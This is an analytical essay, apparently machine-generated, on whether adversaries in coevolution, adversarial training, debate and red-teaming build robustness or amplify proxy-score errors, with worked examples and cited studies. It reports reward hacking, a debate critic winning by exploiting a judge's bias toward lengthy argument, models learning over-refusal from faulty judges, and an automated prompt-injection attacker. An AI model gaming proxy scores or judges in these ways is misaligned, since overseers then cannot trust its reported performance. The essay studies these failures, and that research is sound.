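# Do Adversaries Build Robustness or Amplify the Exploitation of Proxies?

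## Adversarial selection and the two readings of it

Adversarial selection means choosing or training a system by how well it performs against an opponent that searches for ways to make it fail. The system may be a circuit design, a computer program, a game-playing agent or a large language model. The opponent is usually another automatic search process, often a second model. Engineers use opponents because fixed tests give no further guidance once a system passes all of them, while an opponent can keep producing new ones. Some of the new tests will be bad, though, and systems will be selected for passing those too.

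Evolutionary computation, which breeds candidate solutions by mutation and selection, is one of several fields that use adversarial selection. It calls the idea competitive coevolution, in which each candidate's fitness depends on other candidates that are also evolving. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement as two populations, one of solutions and one of tests. Solutions gain fitness by solving tests, and tests gain fitness by defeating solutions. The classic example is Daniel Hillis's sorting networks, which he bred around 1990 against evolving test cases.

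In adversarial training, a machine learning model trains on inputs that an attacker has picked to make it fail. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the designer looks for the model parameters that minimise the expected loss under the worst permitted change to each input. The formula holds the correct label fixed while the input changes, so it assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer.

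*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) later proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In this version, two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, a human judge picks the winner, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

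### A program and an opponent that writes its tests

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the number of days in February of any given year. A careless program returns 29 for every year divisible by four, while a careful one also handles the century rule, under which 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. An opponent writes the tests, each consisting of a year and the answers that count as a pass, and earns a point whenever a program fails.

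The program is the *solver*, which the designers are selecting or training. The test-writer is the *adversary*, a search process that earns reward when the solver does badly or the evaluator makes a mistake. The *evaluator* is whatever turns behaviour into a score, in this case the tests. The *true goal* is what the designers want, a program that gets the calendar right, whether or not anything measures it. The *proxy score* is the number the evaluator gives, and selection acts on it because no other number is available.

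Here x is the solver and t is a test. The true score G(x,t) is 1 if the solver's behaviour on t is good by the true goal and 0 if it is bad. The proxy score P(x,t) is 1 if the evaluator passes that behaviour and 0 if it does not. The error is E(x,t) = P(x,t) − G(x,t). A *false pass* is bad behaviour that the evaluator passes (E = +1), and a *false fail* is good behaviour that it rejects (E = −1). A *valid test* is one on which P equals G and which a good solver could pass. Many real evaluators give graded scores, and the same definitions apply to them, but the yes-or-no case is easier to follow.

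| Test | Careless program | Careful program | What selection on P does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, must answer 28 | G = 1, P = 1 | G = 1, P = 1 | Nothing |
| 1900, must answer 28 | G = 0, P = 0 | G = 1, P = 1 | Prefers the careful program |
| 1900, may answer 28 or 29 | G = 0, P = 1 (false pass) | G = 1, P = 1 | Nothing, and the bug survives |
| 1900, must answer 29 | G = 0, P = 1 (false pass) | G = 1, P = 0 (false fail) | Prefers the careless program |

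The opponent earns one point when a program fails its test, whether the test exposes a bug or wrongly rejects correct code. Once a program has no bugs left, the opponent can score only with a wrong test.

Other papers use related notation. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) defines a single function that returns whether a solution solves a test, so its notation can't represent scoring errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the true objective from the proxy reward. It defines the "proxy gap" as the true score minus the proxy, which has the opposite sign to E.

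Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the programming example in *Code-A1* because even carefully curated benchmarks tend to have only three to five tests per question, too few to tell a correct program from one that passes by luck. One language model writes candidate programs. A second model reads each candidate and writes tests aimed at its weak points, five at a time, each with an input and a predicted answer. The system then runs every input through a reference solution. It discards inputs that crash or repeat, and replaces wrong predicted answers with the reference solution's answers. In the February example, it would change "1900, must answer 29" to "1900, must answer 28". The system then runs the candidate on the remaining tests. It rewards the coder for passing, and the tester in equal parts for writing valid tests and for making the candidate fail.

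The check depends on the quality of the reference tests, which are often poor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from an audit, that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks taken from real code repositories. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require implementation details missing from the task description, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of an older benchmark, covering the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Although no adversary wrote those tests, the auditors selected problems that solvers failed, as an adversary does when it is rewarded for failures, and more than half of the problems they selected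 had faulty scoring.

### The two readings

On the first reading, an adversary exposes flaws by finding tests on which G is low and P reflects it. Solvers with a flaw lose to solvers without it, so selection on P raises G. An adversary that searches better leaves fewer flaws.

On the second reading, an adversary finds gaps between P and G. Its reward depends on the proxy score, so it gains as much from a scoring mistake as from a real flaw. Selection then favours whatever suits the mistakes, and a stronger adversary makes the problem worse because it finds more of them.

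A little algebra shows how the two fit together. Take one test and a population of solvers. Let g be the share of solvers whose behaviour on the test is good, a the share of bad solvers that the evaluator wrongly passes, and b the share of good solvers that it wrongly fails. An adversary that earns a point per failure then collects, on average,

(1 − g)(1 − a) + g·b.

The term (1 − g)(1 − a) is income from real flaws that the evaluator catches, and g·b is income from false fails. On the first reading, the income comes mostly from real flaws, while on the second, too much of it comes from false fails. As solvers improve over a run, g approaches 1, so the income from real flaws falls toward zero while the income from false fails, if anything, grows. An adversary that was useful early on can therefore become harmful later with no change in how it is rewarded.

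The effect of selection on the solvers depends on both kinds of error. If the designers keep only the solvers that pass, the share of good ones goes from g to g(1 − b) / [g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a]. The share rises exactly when a + b is less than 1, which means the evaluator passes good solvers more often than bad ones. If half the solvers are good at the start, one round of selection raises the good share to 82% when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, but lowers it to 44% when a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. Selection can therefore improve the solvers despite a fair amount of error, but the adversary influences how much error there is, because a and b differ from test to test and the adversary picks the tests.

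The rates also change because the solvers change. An evaluator may wrongly pass very few ordinary bad answers, but selection keeps the ones it does pass, and the next round draws on them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for this kind of drift, where optimisation shifts a model toward outputs that score well on the proxy while performance on the true objective gets worse. They add that letting the evaluator adapt along with the model is not guaranteed to prevent this, since the two can converge on shared blind spots.

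Some failures fit neither reading. Designers care about all the uses a solver will have, but selection depends only on the tests the adversary currently offers. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) calls success against current opponents subjective fitness, and attributes the failures of coevolution to uncertainty about whether improving it also improves objective fitness. O'Reilly and colleagues list several such failures: solvers that specialise against some opponents and neglect others, solvers that lose the ability to beat old opponents, populations that cycle through the same strategies, and contests so lopsided that neither side can learn from them. All of these can happen even when every test is scored perfectly.

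### Where the adversary stands

Which reading fits depends partly on what the adversary can touch. It can occupy three positions.

The adversary may choose the solver's inputs, in which case it controls t and does not change the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes such an attacker, a model that writes prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that another model will read. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body or a web page banner, and what counts as a successful attack.

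The adversary may argue to the judge, as a critic in a debate does. It leaves the question and the solver's answer unchanged but adds to what the judge sees, so it acts on P directly. This brings P closer to G if the criticism is good and moves it further away if the criticism is misleading. Winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is usually called *judge hacking*.

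The adversary may instead attack the evaluator, searching for behaviour on which E is large. Designers do this deliberately to find gaps between P and G and fix them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) targets a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. The adversary looks for answers that are probably poor but that the network rates above an ordinary good answer. The researchers then add about a thousand of these answers to the network's training data, labelled as the worse choice.

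Real systems do not always keep to one position. A test-writer that supplies both the input and the expected answer chooses t and also writes part of the evaluator. In Wang and colleagues' Code-A1, the check against a reference solution removes its power over the evaluator. *ACE* (2026) has a single model alternate between writing programs and attacking them. Its adversary supplies inputs with no expected outputs, and the system selects code for training purely from how the programs behave when they run. Wrong expected outputs therefore cannot mislead the solver, but there are also no correct ones to tie P to G.

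### Measuring a system and training it

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Some teams do it only to learn how the system behaves, and others feed the failures back into training. A scoring error causes different problems in the two cases.

When a team measures a solver without training it, the judge's errors distort the measurement but don't change the solver. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit bad behaviour that a judge counts as successful. The paper distinguishes the judge from an "oracle" that applies the true criterion. Its formula for the expected rate is the same as the one for the adversary's reward above, adding the real successes that the judge catches to the harmless responses that it flags by mistake. In the paper's worked example,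 two systems each misbehave half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

The number of tries an adversary gets also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that credited one attack method with 89% success and another with 31%, because the first had 392 responses per prompt to choose from and the second had one. A prompt that draws out bad behaviour 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries. Similarly, if a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, an adversary with 392 tries has a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

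Red-teaming often aims only to find one real example of a dangerous failure, not to estimate how often failures occur. A person can then check the example by hand, so the judge's error rate hardly matters.

When a solver is trained on the failures an adversary finds, mistakes in scoring those failures change how the solver behaves. If a judge counts compliance with harmless requests as a successful attack, a model trained on its verdicts learns to refuse such requests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to measure robustness and to write attacks for training. In testing, GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also wrote attacks used to train GPT-5.6, whose flagship version afterwards failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The defending models that trained alongside GPT-Red were rewarded for finishing their original task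 as well as for resisting the attack, so refusing everything would have forfeited the task reward. The 0.05% failure rate is strong evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers not used in training.

### Both readings in one system

The algebra allows both readings to hold at once, since an adversary can lower one error rate while raising the other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of both effects in one design. A language model was trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge and only source of reward. When the model trained alone, the judge approved more and more wrong solutions, so reward rose while accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage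 points higher and held there, which fits the first reading. The critic in these runs had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew longer and longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward lengthy argument. At the start of the main runs, a little under two thirds of the model's solutions were correct. If the preliminary runs were similar, a critic that won nearly every time must have persuaded the judge to reject a great many correct solutions, which fits the second reading.

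The problems, the judge and the critic's basic incentive were the same in both cases, and a cap of at most 150 words accounted for the different outcomes. The useful question about an adversary is therefore what determines the balance between the flaws it exposes and the errors it exploits.

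## The argument that opponents build robustness

The case for opponents usually begins with the sorting networks that Daniel Hillis bred at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. A network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last step, it still sorts 1, 3, 2 but fails on 3, 2, 1, so only the second input would reveal the flaw.

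Engineers want networks with as few exchanges as possible, and small ones are hard to find. For 16 inputs, a method from 1962 needed 65 exchanges, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. Others then reduced the number to 63, to 62 and, in 1969, to 60, which is still the best known, though nobody has proved that it is the minimum.

### Hosts and parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, first tried ordinary simulated evolution. The population was 65,536 networks of 60 to 120 exchanges each, one at each point of a grid whose opposite edges joined. Most of the smallest known networks open with the same 32 exchanges, so Hillis gave these to every network at the start and set the rest at random. In each generation, the program ran every network on a random sample of inputs, scored it by the share it sorted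 correctly, discarded the worse half and let the survivors mate with others nearby. The score did not reward shortness, but networks could still shrink because each carried two copies of its genes. Where the copies agreed they produced one exchange, and where they differed they produced two, so a network got shorter as its copies came to match. In runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 method.

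Hillis blamed local optima and tests that had become too easy. A few decent networks spread across the grid early on, and improving them further usually meant making them worse first. After the first few generations, nearly every network also sorted nearly every test correctly, so the scores hardly distinguished good networks from slightly worse ones.

The remedy was to let the tests evolve too. The networks became "hosts" and the tests "parasites". Each grid point now held one network and one parasite, a set of 10 to 20 test inputs. The network's score depended on how well it sorted those inputs, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed to sort. Parasites mutated, recombined and bred much as the networks did. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than the record.

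Hillis credits the parasites with two benefits. First, they help the networks escape local optima. When a flawed network spreads over part of the grid, tests that defeat it score well there, so they spread too and the network loses its advantage. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. Second, the parasites make testing more informative. Only tests that expose weaknesses stay common, so a handful is enough to tell networks apart, and each generation takes much less computing.

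The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The paper gives only the best result of each kind and doesn't say how many runs it took. The runs with parasites also seem to have gone on for longer, which may account for part of the improvement, although Hillis claimed less computation per generation as one of the benefits of parasites. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he describes only the evolved tests in detail, because they gave the most interesting results, so readers can't tell how much of the gain required an adversary.

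The scale of the experiment and the 32 exchanges supplied at the start probably mattered as well. In *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*, Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024) coevolved 16-input networks without those initial exchanges and with populations in the hundreds. Across 30 trials, their best networks levelled off at just above 70 exchanges.

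Finding small networks does not require an opponent either. In *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013) used the symmetry of the problem to break it into easier parts, and an evolutionary algorithm to learn which exchanges tend to occur in small networks. Valsalam reports in *Evolving Minimal Size Sorting Networks* that this approach equalled the record of 60 exchanges for 16 inputs and set new records for 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22 inputs.

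### Why the parasites had no scoring errors to find

Hillis's program scored each test just by checking whether the output was in order. This required no reference solution or judgement, so the proxy score P equalled the true score G on every test. Every test was also valid, because a correct network sorts any input. With no false passes or false fails, the adversary's average reward was 1 − g, the share of networks that really failed. A parasite could get no reward from a correct network, however it mutated.

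A network that sorts one parasite's 20 test inputs may still fail on others. However, a 16-input sorting network can be checked completely without trying all of the roughly 21 trillion ways to order 16 different numbers. If it sorts every sequence of sixteen 0s and 1s, it sorts any 16 numbers, and there are only 2^16, or 65,536, such sequences.

To see why, suppose a network sorts some input wrongly, so that a 9 comes out ahead of a 4. We can replace every number above 4 in that input with a 1 and every other number with a 0. An exchange that puts two of the original numbers in order also puts their replacements in order, so the 0s and 1s follow the same paths through the network as the numbers they replaced, and a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on some input therefore also fails on a sequence of 0s and 1s, so 65,536 tests are enough to catch it.

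*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) reports that Hillis tracked the progress of the runs by testing the best network of each generation on the complete set of input cases. The same check works for larger networks, although each extra input doubles the number of cases to test. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that tried to beat the record of 180 exchanges for 31 inputs. Its searches found nothing smaller, and a separate program confirmed that its final network, which uses 180 exchanges, correctly sorts all 2^31 cases (about two billion). With this check, the agent could not have passed off a faulty network as a new record.

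### The argument in five premises

Hillis's explanation can be generalised into an argument that doesn't depend on sorting:

1. The adversary finds real failures, meaning tests on which G is low.
2. The evaluator registers them correctly, so that P is low when the solver fails and high when it succeeds.
3. The solver can vary in ways that fix the failures.
4. The search reaches a fix more easily than it reaches a way of evading the tests.
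5. The solver keeps earlier fixes while it acquires new ones.

If all five premises hold, selection removes flaws and doesn't bring them back, and a better adversary produces a more robust solver. Each premise can fail separately, and exact scoring guarantees only the second.

In Hillis's case, exact scoring also largely supports the first premise, because a parasite could earn points only from real failures. Evolved tests might still be no more useful than random ones. Cartlidge checked this in 30 runs per condition, starting from random networks with 13 inputs and 45 exchanges and giving each parasite 40 test inputs. When the program paired networks and parasites from anywhere in the population, parasites rewarded for causing as many failures as possible did not significantly outperform random tests until the population reached 100.

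Cartlidge's explanation is disengagement, a contest so lopsided that every network fails every test. The parasites have then found plenty of real failures, but the third premise no longer holds, because a slightly better network scores no better than the rest. Consistent with this explanation, networks turned out better when parasites scored highest for causing fewer failures. Hillis's very large population and partly built starting networks probably reduced the risk of disengagement.

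Hillis had also chosen a representation that made faulty networks easier to repair. Almost any change to a working network breaks it, so the program searched among short lists of exchanges, whether or not they sorted correctly, and gave partial credit for the inputs they got right. A mutation changed which positions an exchange compared. The two sets of genes let a network carry extra exchanges for a while, which could help because it can be easier to shorten a correct network than to repair a short one that fails.

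As for the fourth premise, a sorting network has few ways to evade a test. It cannot refuse an input, influence the verdict or behave differently when someone is watching. At most, it can correctly sort the 10 or 20 inputs at its own grid point while remaining wrong about others. That advantage should be brief, because the parasite changes and the network's descendants spread to grid points with different parasites, while a general repair remains useful at all of them.

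The fifth premise is the weakest. The scoring didn't require a network to pass the tests its ancestors had failed. Hillis describes waves of "epidemic and immunity", which could mean steady progress or the same few weaknesses disappearing and returning. The 61-exchange network shows that fixes accumulated at least once, but the paper doesn't measure how often networks lost them.

Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, write that it is still unclear why coevolution produces better designs than ordinary evolution. They analyse a much simpler problem modelled on Hillis's, in which a design and a test are each a string of n bits and the design passes if it has at least as many 1s as the test. The algorithm makes mutated copies of the design and keeps one that passes the current test, if there is one. It then does the same with the test,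 keeping a copy that the design fails, and alternates between the two steps. They prove that, with a low enough mutation rate and enough copies, the algorithm gets close to the best design and the hardest test in expected time polynomial in n. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that treats a design and its test as a single candidate almost certainly needs exponential time, because passing an easy test counts as much as passing a hard one, so the search becomes a random walk.

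The proof supports the second of Hillis's benefits, since the adversary helps by keeping the test just beyond what the current design can pass. However, the model assumes the fifth premise. Its tests lie on a single scale of difficulty, so a design that passes a hard test passes every easier one. Sorting inputs have no such scale, and a change that lets a design sort one input correctly can make it fail on another. Lehre's *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2022) had already shown that, on another simple problem, a coevolutionary algorithm can be efficient in some settings and take exponential time in others.

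### Coevolution compared with ordinary evolution

Two later studies supply the controlled comparisons missing from Hillis's paper. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell chose a task in which the right answer is always known. The solver is a rule for a cellular automaton, here a ring of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, the rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of the three neighbours on either side. From any starting string, the rule should turn the whole ring to 1s if 1s were in the majority and to 0s otherwise. This is difficult because each update uses only seven cells, while the answer depends on all 149. The evaluator makes no mistakes because it only has to count the 1s in the starting string.

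The rules occupied a 30-by-30 grid for 5,000 generations, and each was scored on the nine strings at and around its grid point. In the coevolutionary runs, the strings also evolved, earning points when the rule at their grid point misclassified them. In the ordinary runs, the program generated new strings every generation, with every proportion of 1s equally likely. The setups were otherwise the same. A sophisticated strategy, in which moving patterns carry information around the ring, evolved in 86 of 100 coevolutionary runs and 2 of 100 ordinary runs. Rules that use this strategy typically classify at least 72% of randomly drawn strings correctly.

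Almost all the ordinary runs stopped at a cruder strategy. A typical rule gives the answer 0 unless the string contains a long block of 1s, which then grows until it fills the ring. That works fairly well on strings with a clear majority, which were common in the ordinary runs. In the coevolutionary runs, the strings soon evolved deceptive blocks, such as seven or more 1s in a row in a string made up mostly of 0s. Selection then favoured rules that didn't rely on blocks.

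To test this explanation, Pagie and Mitchell ran another 100 simulations in which only the proportion of 1s evolved and the program arranged the digits at random. Deceptive blocks could no longer evolve, and successes fell from 86 to 23. The first premise therefore explains most of the advantage, because the adversary found real failures that random strings seldom exposed. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the remaining gap, 23 successes against 2, may have arisen because the strings started easy and became harder as the rules improved.

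In the runs that succeeded, however, the best rules did worse on randomly drawn strings when deceptive patterns could evolve, averaging 76% compared with 80% when they could not. Pagie and Mitchell infer that the first group had adapted to unusual strings at the expense of ordinary ones. Part of the difference could also arise because the first average covers 86 successful runs and the second only 23, and the additional successes may have been weaker.

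Pagie and Mitchell also tested five good rules from the end of one run on strings from earlier generations. The rules did better on the strings with deceptive blocks than on random strings with the same proportion of 1s. This fits the fifth premise, since the late rules still resisted the early attacks. But Pagie and Mitchell read it as a sign that the rules were exploiting the blocks, which in those strings indicated the opposite majority. If so, the rules had learned about the adversary as well as the task, and what they had learned about the adversary would not help with strings that no adversary wrote. This is a mild form of the evasion that the fourth premise rules out.

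The fifth premise failed in earlier coevolutionary work on the same task. The strings swung between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, and the rules swung between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Neither improved, even though every verdict was correct. Biologists call such a race without progress Red Queen dynamics. *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization* (Pagie and Hogeweg, 2001) found that successful runs combine information from many tests over many generations, and that cycling prevents this. According to Pagie and Mitchell's description of that work, the cycling occurred when the program continually reshuffled the grid, whereas good rules evolved when it left neighbours in place.

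In *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, Williams (2004) looked more closely at the role of neighbours. The solvers were mathematical formulas that had to match a target function to within 0.01 at all 676 points of a square region. Formulas and test points each filled a 50-by-50 grid. Williams compared five ways of testing the formulas, running each one 50 times for up to 500 generations. A run counted as successful if a correct formula survived for 50 generations.

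| Tests used to score each formula | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The nine nearest evolved points | 39 |
| All 2,500 evolved points on the grid | 26 |
| Nine random points | 7 |
| All 676 points, with more credit for those few formulas solved | 6 |
| All 676 points, weighted equally | 0 |

Scoring every formula on all 676 points measures the true goal more completely than any other method in the table, but it never succeeded. Those runs made small improvements to existing formulas while the population lost its variety. The evolved points gathered first at the edges of the region and later at the centre, where the formulas still had errors. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because giving more credit for rarely solved points also kept the population diverse but succeeded only six times.

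The drop from 39 to 26 when each formula faced the whole grid's evolved points is relevant to the fifth premise. In those runs, groups of test points kept returning to areas the formulas had already learned, which Williams takes as a sign that the formulas were forgetting. Williams suggests that neighbouring tests reduced this forgetting because they can target a particular formula's weaknesses.

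The size of evolved tests' advantage over random ones is less certain. Williams repeated a 1997 study by Pagie and Hogeweg in which coevolution succeeded in 9 of 20 runs and random testing in 7 of 20, a gap that chance could easily produce. Langdon, in *Genetic Programming entries for Ludo Pagie Paulien Hogeweg*, quotes the original paper as saying that coevolving tests in the two-dimensional model were "not much more efficient" than random ones. Williams traced the higher success rate for coevolution to scattering the test points at the start instead of putting them all in one place, but could not explain why random testing had done so much better in the original study.

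Hillis, Pagie and Mitchell, and Williams all used exact scoring, so their results don't show how much the second premise matters. Garbus and colleagues' experiments with sorting networks give some indication. To save computing time, they ran only some of the matches between networks and parasites and estimated the rest from the results of close relatives. When they ran each individual against all the parents on the other side, the estimates were fairly accurate and the networks shrank to just above 70 exchanges, about the same as when they ran every match. When they chose the matches at random, the early estimates were much worse, far fewer networks were correct, and the best ones levelled off at more than 90 exchanges. Garbus and colleagues think the larger errors made selection more likely to pick flawed networks. The two methods also differed in which opponents each network faced, so scoring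 errors may not fully explain the difference.

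## The argument that opponents amplify scoring errors

Hillis's parasites could score only by exposing real faults, because a program can check exactly whether numbers are in order. Few evaluators are that reliable. Human judges, hand-written test suites and language models that grade answers all misjudge some behaviour, and an adversary that tries more tests finds more of these mistakes.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

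Suppose a solver's true score is 0.9 on every test, and the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to each score. A single score is then right on average. But if an adversary tries many tests and keeps the one with the lowest score, it selects the most unfavourable error. The lowest score averages 0.746 over 10 tests, 0.649 over 100 and 0.576 over 1,000.

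| Tests searched | Expected lowest score: true score 0.9, error 0.1 | Expected lowest score: true score 0.8, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The first solver has no weak spot, so its whole drop from 0.90 to 0.58 is noise. This makes the lowest score an unreliable measure of how good a solver is, but it may still work for choosing between solvers. If every solver's scores have errors of the same size, they all drop by the same amount and the better solvers still tend to come out ahead.

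The ranking goes wrong when the evaluator scores some solvers more consistently than others. The second solver in the table is worse, but the errors in its scores are half as large, and it ranks above the first once the adversary searches about 27 tests. Selecting on the lowest score can therefore favour work that is easier to grade over better work. Designers do use the lowest score. O'Reilly and colleagues list the minimum, along with the average and the median, among the ways to combine results from several contests into one fitness value.

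Solvers also have real weaknesses. Suppose the true score varies from test to test with standard deviation s, the scoring error has standard deviation e, and both are normal and independent. Then real weakness accounts for an expected share of s² / (s² + e²) of the gap between the lowest score and the average. If s = 0.2 and e = 0.1 early in a run, that share is 80%. If s falls to 0.05 as the solver becomes more even, and e stays the same, the share drops to 20%. The share doesn't depend on the number of tests, so searching more of them increases the real weakness and the error found in the same proportion.

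That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens to a true goal when someone optimises an imperfect measure of it. They distinguish a weak case, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong case, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution for the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, make harm more likely.

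Their setting has no adversary, but wrong tests produce errors of this kind. Suppose one test in 1,000 has a wrong expected answer and gives a correct solver zero. An adversary that tries 10 tests will almost certainly miss these errors, but one that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. It will then choose that test over one that exposes a genuine but partial weakness, because zero is the lowest possible score. In this case, more search raises the share of errors among the tests the adversary selects.

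### One wrong test among four

A small game shows how a wrong test affects selection. Program A is the February program from the earlier example that applies the century rule, and program B is the one that omits it. The adversary can choose among four tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Test | A (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 2023, must answer 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 2024, must answer 29 | 1 | 1 |
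| 3. 1900, must answer 28 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. 2100, must answer 29 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth test is wrong because February 2100 will have 28 days. Without that test, the adversary can earn points only with test 3, which A passes and B fails, so B disappears and A wins outright.

If test 4 is also allowed and A makes up a share p of the population, the adversary scores 1 − p on average with test 3 and p with test 4. Test 4 scores higher when A is in the majority, so selection then favours B, and test 3 scores higher when B is in the majority, so selection then favours A. The two effects balance only at p = ½, with the adversary using each test half the time. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A real population may circle the balance point without settling there, but either way the right program has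 lost its advantage.

An ordinary average over the four tests would do no better, because each program passes three. Averaging does better once the designers add good tests. Suppose the suite contains 99 tests like the third and one like the fourth. The average weights the bad test by how common it is, so A now passes 99% and B passes 1%, and a designer who uses the whole suite will choose A. The adversary's game has not changed, because the adversary chooses tests by how much it can score with them, not by how common they are. It can still score 1 − p with any of the good tests or p with the bad one, so the balance is still at one half.

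The example allows only two programs. A search that can write new ones might find program C, which treats 1900 correctly but returns 29 for 2100. C passes all four tests and displaces both A and B. The adversary then has nothing left to exploit, and the surviving program contains exactly the error in the test. The damage here is small because a program can make an exception for one year, but a language model trained against a wrong verdict may also change its behaviour on many similar inputs.

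### Exchanging false passes for false fails

False passes (a) lower an adversary's average income, (1 − g)(1 − a) + g·b, and false fails (b) raise it. An adversary that chooses tests will therefore drop lenient ones, which makes it harder for bad solvers to pass, but will also favour tests that reject good work.

The adversary avoids false passes only for solvers that are common at the time. Test 4 gives B a false pass, but the adversary still offers it whenever most of the population is A, because the false fails are worth more. B then benefits from a test that the adversary chose for its false fails.

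Whether the exchange is worth making depends on both rates. Keeping only the solvers that pass multiplies the odds that a solver is good by (1 − b)/a. An adversary helps when this ratio is higher for its tests than for the tests the designers would otherwise use. The rates below are invented to show both possibilities.

| Starting point | Ordinary tests | Adversary's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that miss half the bad solvers | a = 0.5, b = 0.02: odds × 2.0 | a = 0.1, b = 0.2: odds × 8.0 |
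| Tests that miss few bad solvers | a = 0.05, b = 0.02: odds × 19.6 | a = 0.04, b = 0.3: odds × 17.5 |

In the first row, the adversary makes false fails ten times as common but is still well worth having, because the ordinary tests pass so many bad solvers. In the second row, the ordinary tests already pass few bad solvers, so the adversary removes few false passes, and losing good solvers to false fails outweighs that gain. An adversary is therefore most useful where the existing tests are too easy, and least useful where they are already strict and some of them are wrong.

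The ratio probably makes the adversary look somewhat better than it is. It treats all good solvers as equally likely to get a false fail, whereas a wrong test usually rejects a particular kind of good solver. Test 4 fails every program that handles 2100 correctly, so selecting on it leaves only programs that get 2100 wrong. The ratio also counts a false fail only as the loss of one candidate, but when designers train a single model, a false fail pushes the model towards whatever behaviour would have passed.

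### When beating opponents is the wrong measure

Even if the evaluator judges every contest correctly, beating current opponents is only a proxy for being good in general. Cartlidge compares this with rating tennis players by how many matches they win. If their opponents have slow reactions, players can keep winning by hitting the ball harder, and after many generations they may hit hard but inaccurately.

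Players can also exploit a fixed set of opponents. If every opponent is right-handed, players can take advantage of that indefinitely, whereas evolving opponents with an exploitable habit lose and disappear. Cartlidge considers this an advantage of coevolution. This leaves open whether the pressure to beat a changing set of opponents produces general improvement.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised three "number games" to study this. Each solver is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher is better. Selection, however, depends only on contests between solvers, so the experimenter can compare a solver's apparent success with its objective quality.

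In the simplest game, the higher number wins. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe runs of this game with two populations of 25 and numbers from 0 to 100. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each individual met 15 opponents from the other population, but they periodically disengaged when each met only one.

In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) evolved two competing populations of 100-bit strings, where the string with more 1s won each contest. When mutations were equally likely to produce a 1 or a 0, both populations reached the maximum score of 100. They then set the chance of a 1 at 75% for one population and 25% for the other, and the populations disengaged. Once selection stops working, mutation alone should carry the favoured population towards a score of 75 and its opponents towards 25. The favoured population could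 then win every contest while scoring well below 100.

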